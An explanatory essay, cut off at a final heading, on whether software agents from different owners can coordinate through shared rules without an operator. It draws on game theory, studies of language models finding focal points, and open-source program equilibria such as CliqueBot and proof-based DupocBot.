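# Can software agents coordinate through simulated institutions that nobody runs?

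## What it means to follow an institution that nobody runs

A simulated institution is a rule for reaching a joint decision, such as a vote, an auction or a right of way. Nobody operates it, and each participant works out the result for itself. People can follow such rules too, but software makes the idea practical because two programs that run the same deterministic rule on the same data get the same answer. This does not guarantee that agents with different owners will act on that answer.

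For example, two delivery robots from rival companies might arrive at opposite ends of a bridge wide enough for one, with no traffic light or dispatcher. Both companies have programmed their robots to follow the same published rule. The robot that reached the bridge first crosses first, and if both arrived in the same second, the one with the lower serial number does. Each robot can see when the other arrived and read the serial number on its side, so each works out which has priority without exchanging messages, and one crosses while the other waits.

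The situation the rule applies to is called the *base game*. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define it in the standard way, as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a function that gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Suppose a robot gets 2 for driving onto a free bridge, 1 for waiting, because its parcel is late, and 0 for meeting the other robot in the middle, because both have to back out. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

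| | B drives on | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The *institution*, or rule, is a function. It takes inputs, here two arrival times and two serial numbers, and returns an instruction for each agent, here "drive on" for one and "wait" for the other. An agent *follows* the institution when it carries out its instruction and *deviates* when it does anything else. Economists use the word "institution" in a similar sense. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) treats institutions as "rules of the game" rather than organisations. He warns that the "legal" game contains only the moves that the rules allow, while the "true" game, which people actually play, also contains illegal ones. Because nobody is at the bridge to stop a robot from jumping the queue, the base game has to be the true game.

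A rule without a tie-break, such as the serial number, can fail. Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved this in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* for the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle. Philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two chopsticks to eat. If they run identical deterministic programs, start in identical states and have no central coordinator, no program can guarantee that anyone ever eats. In the proof, the philosophers take turns, one step each. If they all begin a round in the same state, they all end it in the same state, so nobody gets ahead. Two identical robots that arrive together without serial numbers are stuck for the same reason, since each does whatever the other does. Lehmann and Rabin solved the problem by letting each philosopher choose at random which chopstick to reach for first, which reduces the probability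 of permanent deadlock to zero.

Rules like the one at the bridge exist outside thought experiments. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) designed traffic laws for mobile robots on a grid, to avoid the need for a central arbiter or negotiation on the spot. At certain junctions the first robot to arrive goes first, and in a tie a robot travelling along a column has priority over one travelling along a row. Airliners use a tie-break closer to the serial number. In the collision-avoidance logic that EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) examines, only the aircraft with the lower transponder address can initiate a reversal of the manoeuvre the two have coordinated.

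### When the rule picks out an equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The bridge has two equilibria in which neither robot randomises. In one, A drives on and B waits, and in the other they swap roles. If A drives on, B earns 1 by waiting and 0 by driving on. If B waits, A earns 2 by driving on and 1 by waiting. The priority rule always selects one of these two equilibria, so a robot that expects the other to follow the rule does best by following it too.

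The rule adds a way to choose between them. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, use the same payoffs for two farmers and one piece of land, and point out that without a signal there is also an equilibrium in which each side flips a coin. In that equilibrium, the robots at the bridge would collide a quarter of the time and earn 1 each on average. Under "first come, first served", each earns 1.5 on average if both are equally likely to arrive first.

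Each robot still needs some confidence that the other will follow the rule. Let $r$ be the probability that the other robot does. A robot with priority earns $2r$ on average by driving on and 1 by waiting. A robot without priority earns 1 by waiting and $2(1-r)$ on average by driving on. In both cases, following the rule is the better choice when $r$ is above one half. That threshold is low, but the robot needs some basis for estimating $r$, and whether the other robot follows the rule depends on what that robot expects in turn. *Common knowledge* of the rule removes this doubt at every level, because everyone knows the rule, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Coordinating at the bridge doesn't strictly require common knowledge, but it is the cleanest assumption, and theorists often start from it.

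Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* uses a game to show the limit of what a shared signal can do. Players wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each writes down one player's name. If all the names match, the named player gets $200 and everyone else gets $100; otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, a stranger walks in and puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payoffs, yet everyone may well write that player's name because they expect the others to. If instead each player gets $100 every time anyone writes his name, each writes his own, and no crown, "no matter how big and shiny", will get him to write another's.

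### When it does not

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a game in which self-interest works against cooperation. Suppose that each of two robots, before setting off, can sweep the snow from a ramp that only the other robot uses. Each robot starts with a payoff of 1. Sweeping lowers the sweeper's payoff by 1 and raises the other robot's by 2. A robot cooperates if it sweeps and defects if it leaves the snow.

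| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Papers use different payoffs for this game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), for instance, uses 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of the 3, 2, 1 and 0 in this table. Only the order matters for a single round. In this table, A earns 1 more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

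Suppose the two companies now publish a rule that reads "both robots sweep". Both robots know the rule and compute its output without error, but each would gain by ignoring it. A more complex rule could use a vote or a lottery, but any robot it assigned to sweep would still give up 1 by complying. The only rule that both would always follow is "both defect", and Hindriks and Guala decline to call that an institution because each player can arrive at it without considering the other.

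The point holds well beyond this game. *Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) argues that enacting a law does not change people's possible actions, the physical consequences or their preferences over those consequences. The set of Nash equilibria therefore stays the same, and a law can only coordinate expectations about which equilibrium people will play. The argument assumes that nobody minds breaking a law as such. A company could build a robot with a preference against breaking laws, but this only moves the dilemma from the robots to the companies, because the company whose robot quietly leaves the snow gets the payoff of 3.

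If the rule's output is an equilibrium of the base game, the agents need only agree on the rule and its inputs. If it is not, something has to make one agent's compliance depend on the others'. Suppose that robot B can detect A's intention to defect with probability $q$ and never raises a false alarm. B defects if it detects that intention and sweeps otherwise. Defecting then earns A $3(1-q) + 1 \cdot q = 3 - 2q$, while sweeping earns 2, so A has nothing to gain from defecting once $q$ reaches one half. But B would earn 3 by defecting when it foresees that A will sweep, so foresight alone does not give B a reason to sweep. B has to be committed to sweeping in that case, in a way that A can rely on.

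Software offers an unusual way to make such a commitment. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes this as two games: the programs play the base game, and their designers play a higher game in which the moves are programs. A company that submits a shirking robot then faces an opponent that reads the robot's code and responds to it. Cooperation that is not stable in the base game can be stable in the designers' game, as a *program equilibrium* (a set of programs in which no player gains by replacing its own).

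### Institutions that somebody does run

The older way to give agents a reason to comply is to put someone in charge. A server could control a gate on the bridge and open it for one robot at a time. A court could fine a robot that leaves the snow, and in the table above any fine larger than 1 makes sweeping the better choice whatever the other robot does. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, could hold a deposit from each company and pay it out only on proof of sweeping. Nobody in particular runs the blockchain, but its computers still execute the rule and move the money, so it belongs with the server and the court. All three impose consequences on an agent that ignores the output, whereas in a simulated institution the only consequences come from what the other agents choose to do.

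Hurwicz mentions a borderline case, the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The spikes work without an operator. They are best treated as part of the base game, because they change the consequences of an action whatever rule the drivers have in mind.

The dining philosophers problem shows the same contrast. It is often solved with a "waiter", a part of the operating system that decides which program may use a resource. A forum post, *Newcombness of the Dining Philosophers Problem*, asks whether autonomous programs could manage without one, and a reply proposes that they all run some well-known adjudicating algorithm and obey its decision.

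The underlying problem remains even when an institution has an operator. Judges and jailers are players too, as Mailath and colleagues stress, and a fine deters only if they expect one another to collect it. Hurwicz describes a regress in which every guardian needs a guardian. If the regress stops anywhere, it stops at people who enforce a rule because they expect the others to, so even courts depend on a rule that nobody above them runs. In an example from Mailath and colleagues, Mexican law lost its force in California when the United States took the territory from Mexico, but people went on applying it for a long time.

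### Four questions

Whether agents can do without an operator in a given case comes down to four things.

1. Do the agents share the rule?
2. Do they share the inputs?
3. Does anyone gain by deviating?
4. Can they afford the computation?

Publishing a rule is not enough for agents to share it. Hindriks and Guala cite American motorways with an official limit of 65 miles per hour. Many drivers go between 65 and 75, and the police mostly tolerate it. A robot that assumed drivers followed the written limit would predict the traffic badly. A French law from 1799 against women wearing trousers was still on the books in 2010, long after anyone had tried to enforce it.

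Even when the robots agree on the rule, its inputs can cause problems. If their clocks differ by two seconds, each robot may record itself as the first to arrive, correctly conclude from the rule that it has priority, and drive on. One remedy is a rule that needs almost no inputs. Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplest traffic law sends every robot around the whole grid along one fixed winding path, so the robots never collide even if they cannot sense each other. The drawback is that a robot may have to travel the entire grid to reach an adjacent square. A harder problem is *private information*, facts about an agent that the others cannot observe. If the rule gave the bridge to the more urgent parcel, each robot would gain by calling its own parcel urgent.

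Designers who control every agent can ignore whether any agent would gain by deviating. Early work on traffic laws for robots assumed that all programmers would obey. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) dropped this assumption because some laws would be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. He looked for stable laws, which no agent has reason to break, and measured how well an agent does by the worst outcome it risks rather than by its average payoff. Stable laws do not exist for every game, and finding one is computationally intractable in general.

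An agent that has found a rule still has to work out what it requires. The priority rule at the bridge only requires comparing two numbers, or four in a tie, but other rules take far more computation. A server would compute the result once, whereas in a simulated institution every agent has to compute it in time to act on it.

San Francisco's power failure of 20 December 2025 tested one such rule. When the traffic lights went out, Waymo's driverless taxis treated each junction as a four-way stop, a rule that every driver applies alone. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested a confirmation check before moving, and a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars froze and caused traffic jams, as Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*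 (2025) reported. The delays came from the confirmation checks, the one step that the cars could not complete by themselves.

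## Picking the same rule without talking

Suppose nobody gains by deviating and the agents only have to settle on the same rule. Two delivery robots from different companies can each carry a small parcel alone and earn 1. They can also meet at a depot and carry a heavy parcel together, which earns each robot 2, but a robot that goes to the depot alone earns 0. The rule is "meet at the depot at noon". A robot abstains if it carries a small parcel instead.

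| | B follows | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A abstains** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both robots following is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both abstaining. If A thinks that B will follow with probability $p$, following earns A $2p$ on average and abstaining earns 1, so A does at least as well by following when $p$ is one half or more. If each robot expects the other to abstain, both abstain and earn 1 instead of 2. The natural remedy is to send a message and ask for confirmation.

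### Why confirmations never end

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a puzzle about such messages, the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy-held valley. They win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless sure the other will. The enemy may capture their messengers.

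Every messenger happens to get through. General A sends "attack at dawn". A cannot tell whether it arrived, and General B would not attack without it, so A waits for a confirmation. B sends one but cannot tell whether it arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. B therefore needs a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on.

No exchange of messages, however clever, can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose one could, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange used as few as possible. The only exchange this argument doesn't rule out is one with no messages, and then B never hears of the plan.

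Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first message, B knows the plan, and after B's confirmation, A knows that B knows it. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels. *Common knowledge revisited* restates the general theorem that when delivery is not guaranteed, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without it.

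Unlike the generals, most agents would accept good odds instead of certainty. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that coordination can still fail when players only try to maximise their average payoff. In his game, only one of two players learns which of two coordination problems they face. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, retell it with generals and probabilities, and it can be retold with the robots too. Suppose the depot is closed one day in ten, going there on those days earns nothing, and only A can see whether it is open. If it is open, A's radio automatically sends B a message, B's radio automatically confirms it, A's radio confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

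On a day when B hears nothing, either the depot is closed (probability 0.1) or it is open and A's message was lost (probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009). B therefore estimates a probability of about 92% that the depot is closed, and abstains.

Now suppose that A sees an open depot but receives no confirmation. Either A's message went missing, or it arrived and B's confirmation went missing. A lost message is slightly more likely, because B sends a confirmation only if the message arrives. With a loss rate of $\varepsilon$, the probability that A's own message went missing is

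$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon},$$

or 50.25% here. In that case B has heard nothing and abstains. The chance that B follows is therefore at most 49.75%, just short of one half, so A abstains too.

B is in the same position when it has received one message but no reply to its confirmation. The confirmation probably went missing, in which case A stays away. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. On an open day, the radios send about 100 messages on average before one fails to arrive. By then both robots know that the depot is open, each knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, but both still stay away.

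### Enough confidence instead of certainty

The robots do much better if they switch the confirmations off, so that A sends a single message when the depot is open and B never replies. If A goes to the depot whenever it is open and B goes whenever it receives the message, neither has a reason to change. A is 99% sure that B will come, and B is certain that A will. They meet on 99% of open days because A no longer expects a reply and infers nothing from silence. It is still an equilibrium for both to stay away, but no longer the only one.

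*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced the concept that separates the two cases, *common p-belief*. A fact is common $p$-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least $p$, everyone gives a probability of at least $p$ to everyone's doing so, and so on without end. Nobody can check infinitely many levels, but *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) sets out an equivalent test. The fact is common $p$-belief if an event has happened such that, whenever it happens, every agent gives a probability of at least $p$ both to the event and to the fact.

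If A sends B a single message, the event to test is "the message arrived". When it happens, B is certain of it, A gives it 99%, and both are certain that the depot is open, so it is common 0.99-belief that the depot is open. If every message that arrives is confirmed, including the confirmations, no event passes the test for any $p$ of one half or more.

In a strict equilibrium, each agent would lose by changing its choice alone. If a finite game has a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, the same choices remain an equilibrium when the payoffs are only common $p$-belief, for some $p$ below 1. How high $p$ must be depends on the stakes. In Morris and Shin's version, the payoff is 1 for a successful attack, $-M$ for a failed one and 0 for staying put, so a general attacks only if he thinks the probability that the other will attack is at least $M/(M+1)$. A messenger who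 gets lost one time in a hundred is reliable enough if $M$ is 9, when the general needs 90%, but not if $M$ is 999, when he needs 99.9%.

Morris warns against confusing common p-belief with a weaker condition, in which A is confident that B is confident that A is confident of some fact, and so on for every chain of this kind. Common p-belief also requires each agent to be confident that *both* are confident, and two things that are each likely need not be likely together. Morris constructs examples in which every chain almost always holds at a confidence level such as 99%, but the agents never have common belief in the fact, even at 51%.

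Coordination also depends on how the losses are split. In the depot game, a robot that abstains keeps its 1 while the other makes a wasted trip. If a wasted trip instead leaves both robots with 0, following still earns $2p$, but abstaining earns only $1-p$, and the threshold falls from one half to one third. The 49.75% that was just too low is now well above the threshold, and the robots can meet on 99% of open days even with the endless confirmations. Morris and Shin make the same change to the generals' payoffs and find that coordination becomes possible under any communication protocol, provided the enemy is unprepared often enough. Coordination is also easy when the agents do as they are told, as when one company owns both robots.

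A rule that outputs a number on a continuous scale may need exactly shared inputs where a rule that outputs "go" or "wait" does not. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, meeting somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but they also want to stand close together. The local general sees the weather, and the visitor has a forecast that is right, say, 99% of the time. On a dry day, the local general does best by standing 1% of the way from the spot the visitor picks when the forecast is dry towards the spot he picks when it is wet, in case the forecast was wrong. The visitor adjusts in the same way, and the only choices that survive these adjustments put both generals at one fixed spot whatever the weather. If they could choose only between the two ends of the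 street, the same forecast would be accurate enough for them to choose according to the weather.

### Rules that stand out

Agents that cannot send any messages need another source of confidence that they are following the same rule. Halpern and Moses suggest that membership of a community can provide it. Licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means, and a designer can give all processors the same information before they join a system. Robots built to a single published standard share knowledge in this way.

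Strangers who could use any of several standards need a *focal point*, an option that stands out to all of them for reasons other than its payoff. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. When two people win a prize only if they name the same side of a coin, most say heads, although tails would pay just as well. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that this coordination depends entirely on the labels. An agent that cannot use the names of its $n$ options can only pick at random with equal odds, so two such agents match with probability $1/n$.

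An option can stand out in several ways. It has *primary salience* if it comes to an agent's mind. Under *secondary salience*, an agent chooses an option because it expects the other agent to think of it. *Schelling salience* relies on a criterion, such as "the smallest positive whole number", that singles out one answer, even if few people would name it unprompted.

An algorithm can stand out even when no action does. Suppose two robots must divide ten parcels without talking, and both lose if they claim the same parcel or leave one behind. There are 1,024 ways to divide the parcels, and probably none is obvious. But "each parcel goes to the nearer robot" is an obvious method. Both robots can settle on it before they know where the parcels are, and so before either knows which ones it will take.

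An obvious action needs no further work once an agent has thought of it, but an obvious algorithm works only if the agents also agree on every detail that affects the output, such as whether to measure distance by road and who takes a parcel that lies exactly halfway. Each must also expect the other to carry out the result even when it looks odd. Their methods can differ as long as the outputs match. A robot that measures by road and one that measures in a straight line will coordinate on any day when both methods divide the parcels the same way.

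### What language models pick

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether more than 20 language models find the same focal points as people. They took 28 questions, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham, from earlier experiments with about 50 people. The options in one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The instruction was to pick an option, guess a partner's pick, or choose the same option as the partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

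The score is the *coordination index*, the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. If $m_j$ of the $n$ answers name option $j$, it is

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 when choices are random and 5 when everyone picks the same one of five options.

The main comparison pools seven models from three families. When simply picking an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When the task was to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. For example, people mostly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On a question about prizes, people converged on money and scored 4.33, while the models tended to choose chocolate and scored 2.71. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980,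 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two GPT-oss models, whose weights OpenAI has published, and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then took the first option on the list. That rule works if both agents see the list in the same order, but the experimenters had shuffled it.

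Changing the prompt had mixed results. One version, called "all-features", nearly gave the models a common algorithm by telling them to prefer an option that is unique in some respect, then one that is extreme, then one that is central. It had little effect overall, and the Llama models' score on the Nottingham coordination task fell from 2.50 to 2.05. A likely reason is that each model had to decide which property made an option "unique" or "central", so models following the same rule could still pick different options.

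The "culture" prompt worked much better. For the coordination task, it told each model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a human from the same city, and that it should choose what the two of them would like. With this prompt, the pooled models matched or surpassed people in both cities, and the score on the question about days and times rose to 4.74. However, the experimenters gave the models this shared background, which is closer to building in a convention beforehand than to strangers finding one.

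Another of their tests, the Bargaining Table, has an obvious algorithm to find. Two players each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. With five disks there are 32 ways to agree. A simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player earned a combined 65.6 points across the games when paired with people's recorded choices, compared with 51.5 for two people. A GPT-oss model in the program's place reached 60.8. The model may have used the same rule, but similar scores do not prove it.

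Ballestero and colleagues put 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world", to 301 people and to 16 models in November 2025. Open questions have no list of options whose order could affect the answers. The researchers rewarded one group for any valid answer, one for matching a partner and one for differing from a partner. The table shows the share of pairs that gave the same answer.

| Rewarded for | People | Copies of the same model |
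|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Matching | 31% | 72% |
| Differing | 4% | 27% |

Much of the models' success at matching is because copies tend to give the same answer anyway, but the models also adapted to the task. They answered 1 only 5.8% of the time when any positive number would do, and 78.8% of the time when they had to match. In the depot game a robot needs a 50% chance of matching, and 15 of the 16 models exceeded that on average when paired with their own copies. Pairs of different models agreed less often, which is a problem for rival companies because they may well use different models.

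In games like the bridge, the robots have to do different things. Copies of one model still clash in about a quarter of cases (last row of the table), so they too need a tie-break such as the serial number.

In both studies the models chose cities, prizes and disks. Neither study had them choose an institution, such as a voting rule, and act on its result, or tested whether agents that start from different rules can settle on a common one. Choosing an institution is harder than naming a city because it involves several choices at once. Suppose two agents must pick the same voting rule, tie-breaking method and rounding method, and that they match on each with a probability of 72%, independently of the others. They would match on all three only 37% of the time, too rarely for the depot game. If they could instead name one complete published specification, they would have only one choice to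 match on.

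## Programs that cooperate after reading or proving things about each other

A shared rule was enough at the depot, but on the snowy ramps each robot gains by ignoring it. Both robots will sweep only if each one's decision to sweep depends on the other's, and an open-source game makes that dependence possible.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) contains the simplest program of this kind, which later writers call CliqueBot. CliqueBot compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

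If both companies submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both robots sweep and each earns 2. If company A submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so B's robot leaves the snow. A's robot then earns 0 by sweeping and 1 by not sweeping. Since A can earn at most 1 by deviating, instead of 2, the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. Both texts are fixed before either program runs, so the comparison is not circular. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so each company still needs some reason to expect the other to submit CliqueBot.

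This kind of cooperation also requires each program to play against the same program it read. Tennenholtz has both players submit their programs to one computer that runs them. The computer ensures that the text B reads is the program that acts for A, but it doesn't choose the outcome or punish anyone. Two robots on a street would need another way to ensure this. Otherwise, a company could publish CliqueBot and run a different program.

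The same construction supports many other outcomes. A player's *threat point* is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as it can:

$$v_i = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

Here $s_i$ is player $i$'s action, $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the other players' choices, which may be random, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. On the ramps the threat point is 1, because a robot can always earn 1 by leaving the snow, and the other robot can keep it from earning more. Under Tennenholtz's *folk theorem*, program equilibria can produce exactly those payoffs that give every player at least its threat point and that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like. The name comes from similar theorems about repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds. Here the programs can punish a deviation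 within the single round because it is visible in the deviating program's text.

Suppose A sweeps with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$. On average A earns $1 - a + 2b$ and B earns $1 - b + 2a$. Both get at least 1 as long as neither robot sweeps more than twice as often as the other. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which both sweep every time, and another in which A sweeps every time and B only half the time. In the second, A earns 1, the same as if nobody ever swept, while B earns 2.5, but A cannot do better by changing only its own program. Each equilibrium needs its own program text, and the companies have to pick the same text.

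*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) generalises from programs to *commitment devices*, which fix a player's action according to the device the other player has chosen. For example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both hire one, the lawyers cooperate. Each device must respond to the other device, not to the action it produces. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other charges, they cannot both keep their promises.

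Their folk theorem covers more payoffs than Tennenholtz's because the players can coordinate their randomness. In one of their games, two players earn 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player earns 10 and the other earns nothing. Letting a fair coin decide who fights gives each player 5 on average. If the players randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both give way, and the highest average payoff they can both get is 3⅛.

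The devices can toss the coin themselves. Each player attaches a random number between 0 and 1 to its device. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, and the first player fights if the result is below one half. If one player draws its number uniformly, the result is uniform whatever the other player picks, so neither can rig the toss. The loser can't back out, because its device has already committed it to the result.

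All these equilibria require the players to choose matching devices. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but fairly likely to if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible implementations. CliqueBot is an extreme case. Critch (2016) calls its equilibrium "highly fragile" in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the other copy defects against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Levine (2026) points out in *Math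 for AI safety* that CliqueBot also defects against an equivalent program in a different format or language. Rival companies that each maintain their own code would hardly ever have identical programs.

### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the code looks. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot's search for a proof may never end, so Critch limited each proof to $k$ symbols. The limited version is called DupocBot(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

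```
DupocBot(k), given the opponent's program:
    look through every possible proof of at most k symbols
    if one proves "the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

The proofs belong to a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so the system can prove facts about programs. If everything the system proves is true, nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it sweeps only when it has a proof that the other robot sweeps. An opponent therefore never earns 3 against it. If two copies of DupocBot sweep for each other, neither company can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

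Both programs sweep, and so cooperate, once $k$ is large enough. This is hard to see because A sweeps only if it finds a proof that B sweeps, and B sweeps only if it finds a proof that A sweeps. The proof seems to have to show that A finds a proof that B finds a proof, and so on forever, which could not fit into $k$ symbols. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics at several talks what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect.

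The reason is *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S itself. A system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it can already prove, although we normally take it for granted that whatever has a proof is true. Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works if the patient believes in it. If the patient reasons in the way the theorem requires, knowing this about the cure is enough to make them believe in it, and so the cure works.

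For the robots, let S be "both copies of DupocBot(k) sweep". If S had a proof short enough for the copies to find, both would find it and sweep, which would make S true. The formal system can prove this from the code alone, so S meets the condition of Löb's theorem and therefore has a proof. Critch's bounded version of the theorem shows that the proof fits into $k$ symbols when $k$ is large, so both copies find it and sweep.

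The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, both robots sweep."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. L says that if it has a proof, both robots sweep. Together with step 1, this gives a proof that both robots sweep.
3. The robots find that proof, so both sweep.
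4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if L has a proof, both robots sweep. This is exactly what L says, so L now has a proof.
5. By steps 1 to 3 again, both robots sweep.

No such argument works for defection, because DupocBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof that it will defect.

Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with programs that have different comments or are written in other languages. According to Critch and colleagues, it cooperates with any opponent that reliably rewards easily verified cooperation. The opponent's own cooperation must also be easy to verify. If a robot would sweep but its code is too tangled for a short proof that it will, DupocBot doesn't cooperate with it.

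Searching for a proof is the main practical obstacle. The bounded theorem guarantees that some $k$ is large enough, but Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. Trying every string is practical only for very short proofs, because an alphabet of two symbols already gives about $10^{301}$ strings of length 1,000. Checking a given proof takes far less computation. Critch and colleagues note that if both programs happen to try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Companies that agreed on a rule in advance could publish the proof with it. Otherwise they need more efficient search methods, or programs that run each other instead of proving things about each other.

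### From sweeping to any rule

The same design works for institutions in general. Let a rule $f$ assign the actions $f_A(x)$ to A and $f_B(x)$ to B, given inputs $x$. A's program does $f_A(x)$ if it can prove that B does $f_B(x)$, and otherwise takes a fallback action that holds B to its threat point. B's program does the same with the roles reversed. A short proof that both programs follow $f$ would lead both to follow it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and both do follow it.

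To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose company B submits a different program. If A's robot can still prove that B's robot does its part, then B's robot does it and B earns the same as before. If A's robot can't prove this, it takes the fallback action and B gets at most its threat point. So B has no reason to deviate if the rule gives it at least its threat point.

When the inputs are random, each program has to prove more than that the other will do its part today. Suppose the companies want only one ramp swept each morning, and a public coin toss decides which robot sweeps. The sweeper earns 0 and the other robot earns 3, so each averages 1.5, compared with 1 if neither swept. If the programs check only the day's instruction, a company can gain by submitting a robot that never sweeps. When the toss picks the other robot, that robot can prove that the cheater will follow its instruction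 to leave the snow, so it sweeps and the cheater earns 3. When the toss picks the cheater, neither robot sweeps and the cheater earns 1. The cheater therefore averages 2 instead of 1.5.

The remedy is to require a proof that the other robot would obey the rule whichever way the coin landed. A robot that never sweeps then never has its ramp swept, and earns 1 every day. The companies must also submit their programs before the toss, because a company that already knew it had lost would not agree to sweep.

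Programs that check for different rules can miss an outcome that both companies want. Suppose A's rule is "both sweep at six" and B's is "both sweep at seven". A's robot sweeps at six only if it can prove that B's robot sweeps at six. But B's robot sweeps at seven or not at all, so no such proof exists and A's robot leaves the snow. B's robot leaves it for the same reason. Each company earns 1, although either rule would have given both 2. The programs can still succeed on a day when the two rules give the same instructions, provided they check only that day's instructions and a short proof shows that these match.

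A program could accept several rules and try them in order, but such a program is hard to design. Critch and colleagues describe a game with a third action, "encroach", which is even more tempting and harmful than defecting. A sensible program would aim for mutual cooperation, fall back on mutual defection if that fails, and encroach only as a last resort. Designing it was one of their ten open problems, because the second proof search has to depend on the failure of the first, and it is not clear how to apply Löb's theorem there.

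### Programs that look friendlier

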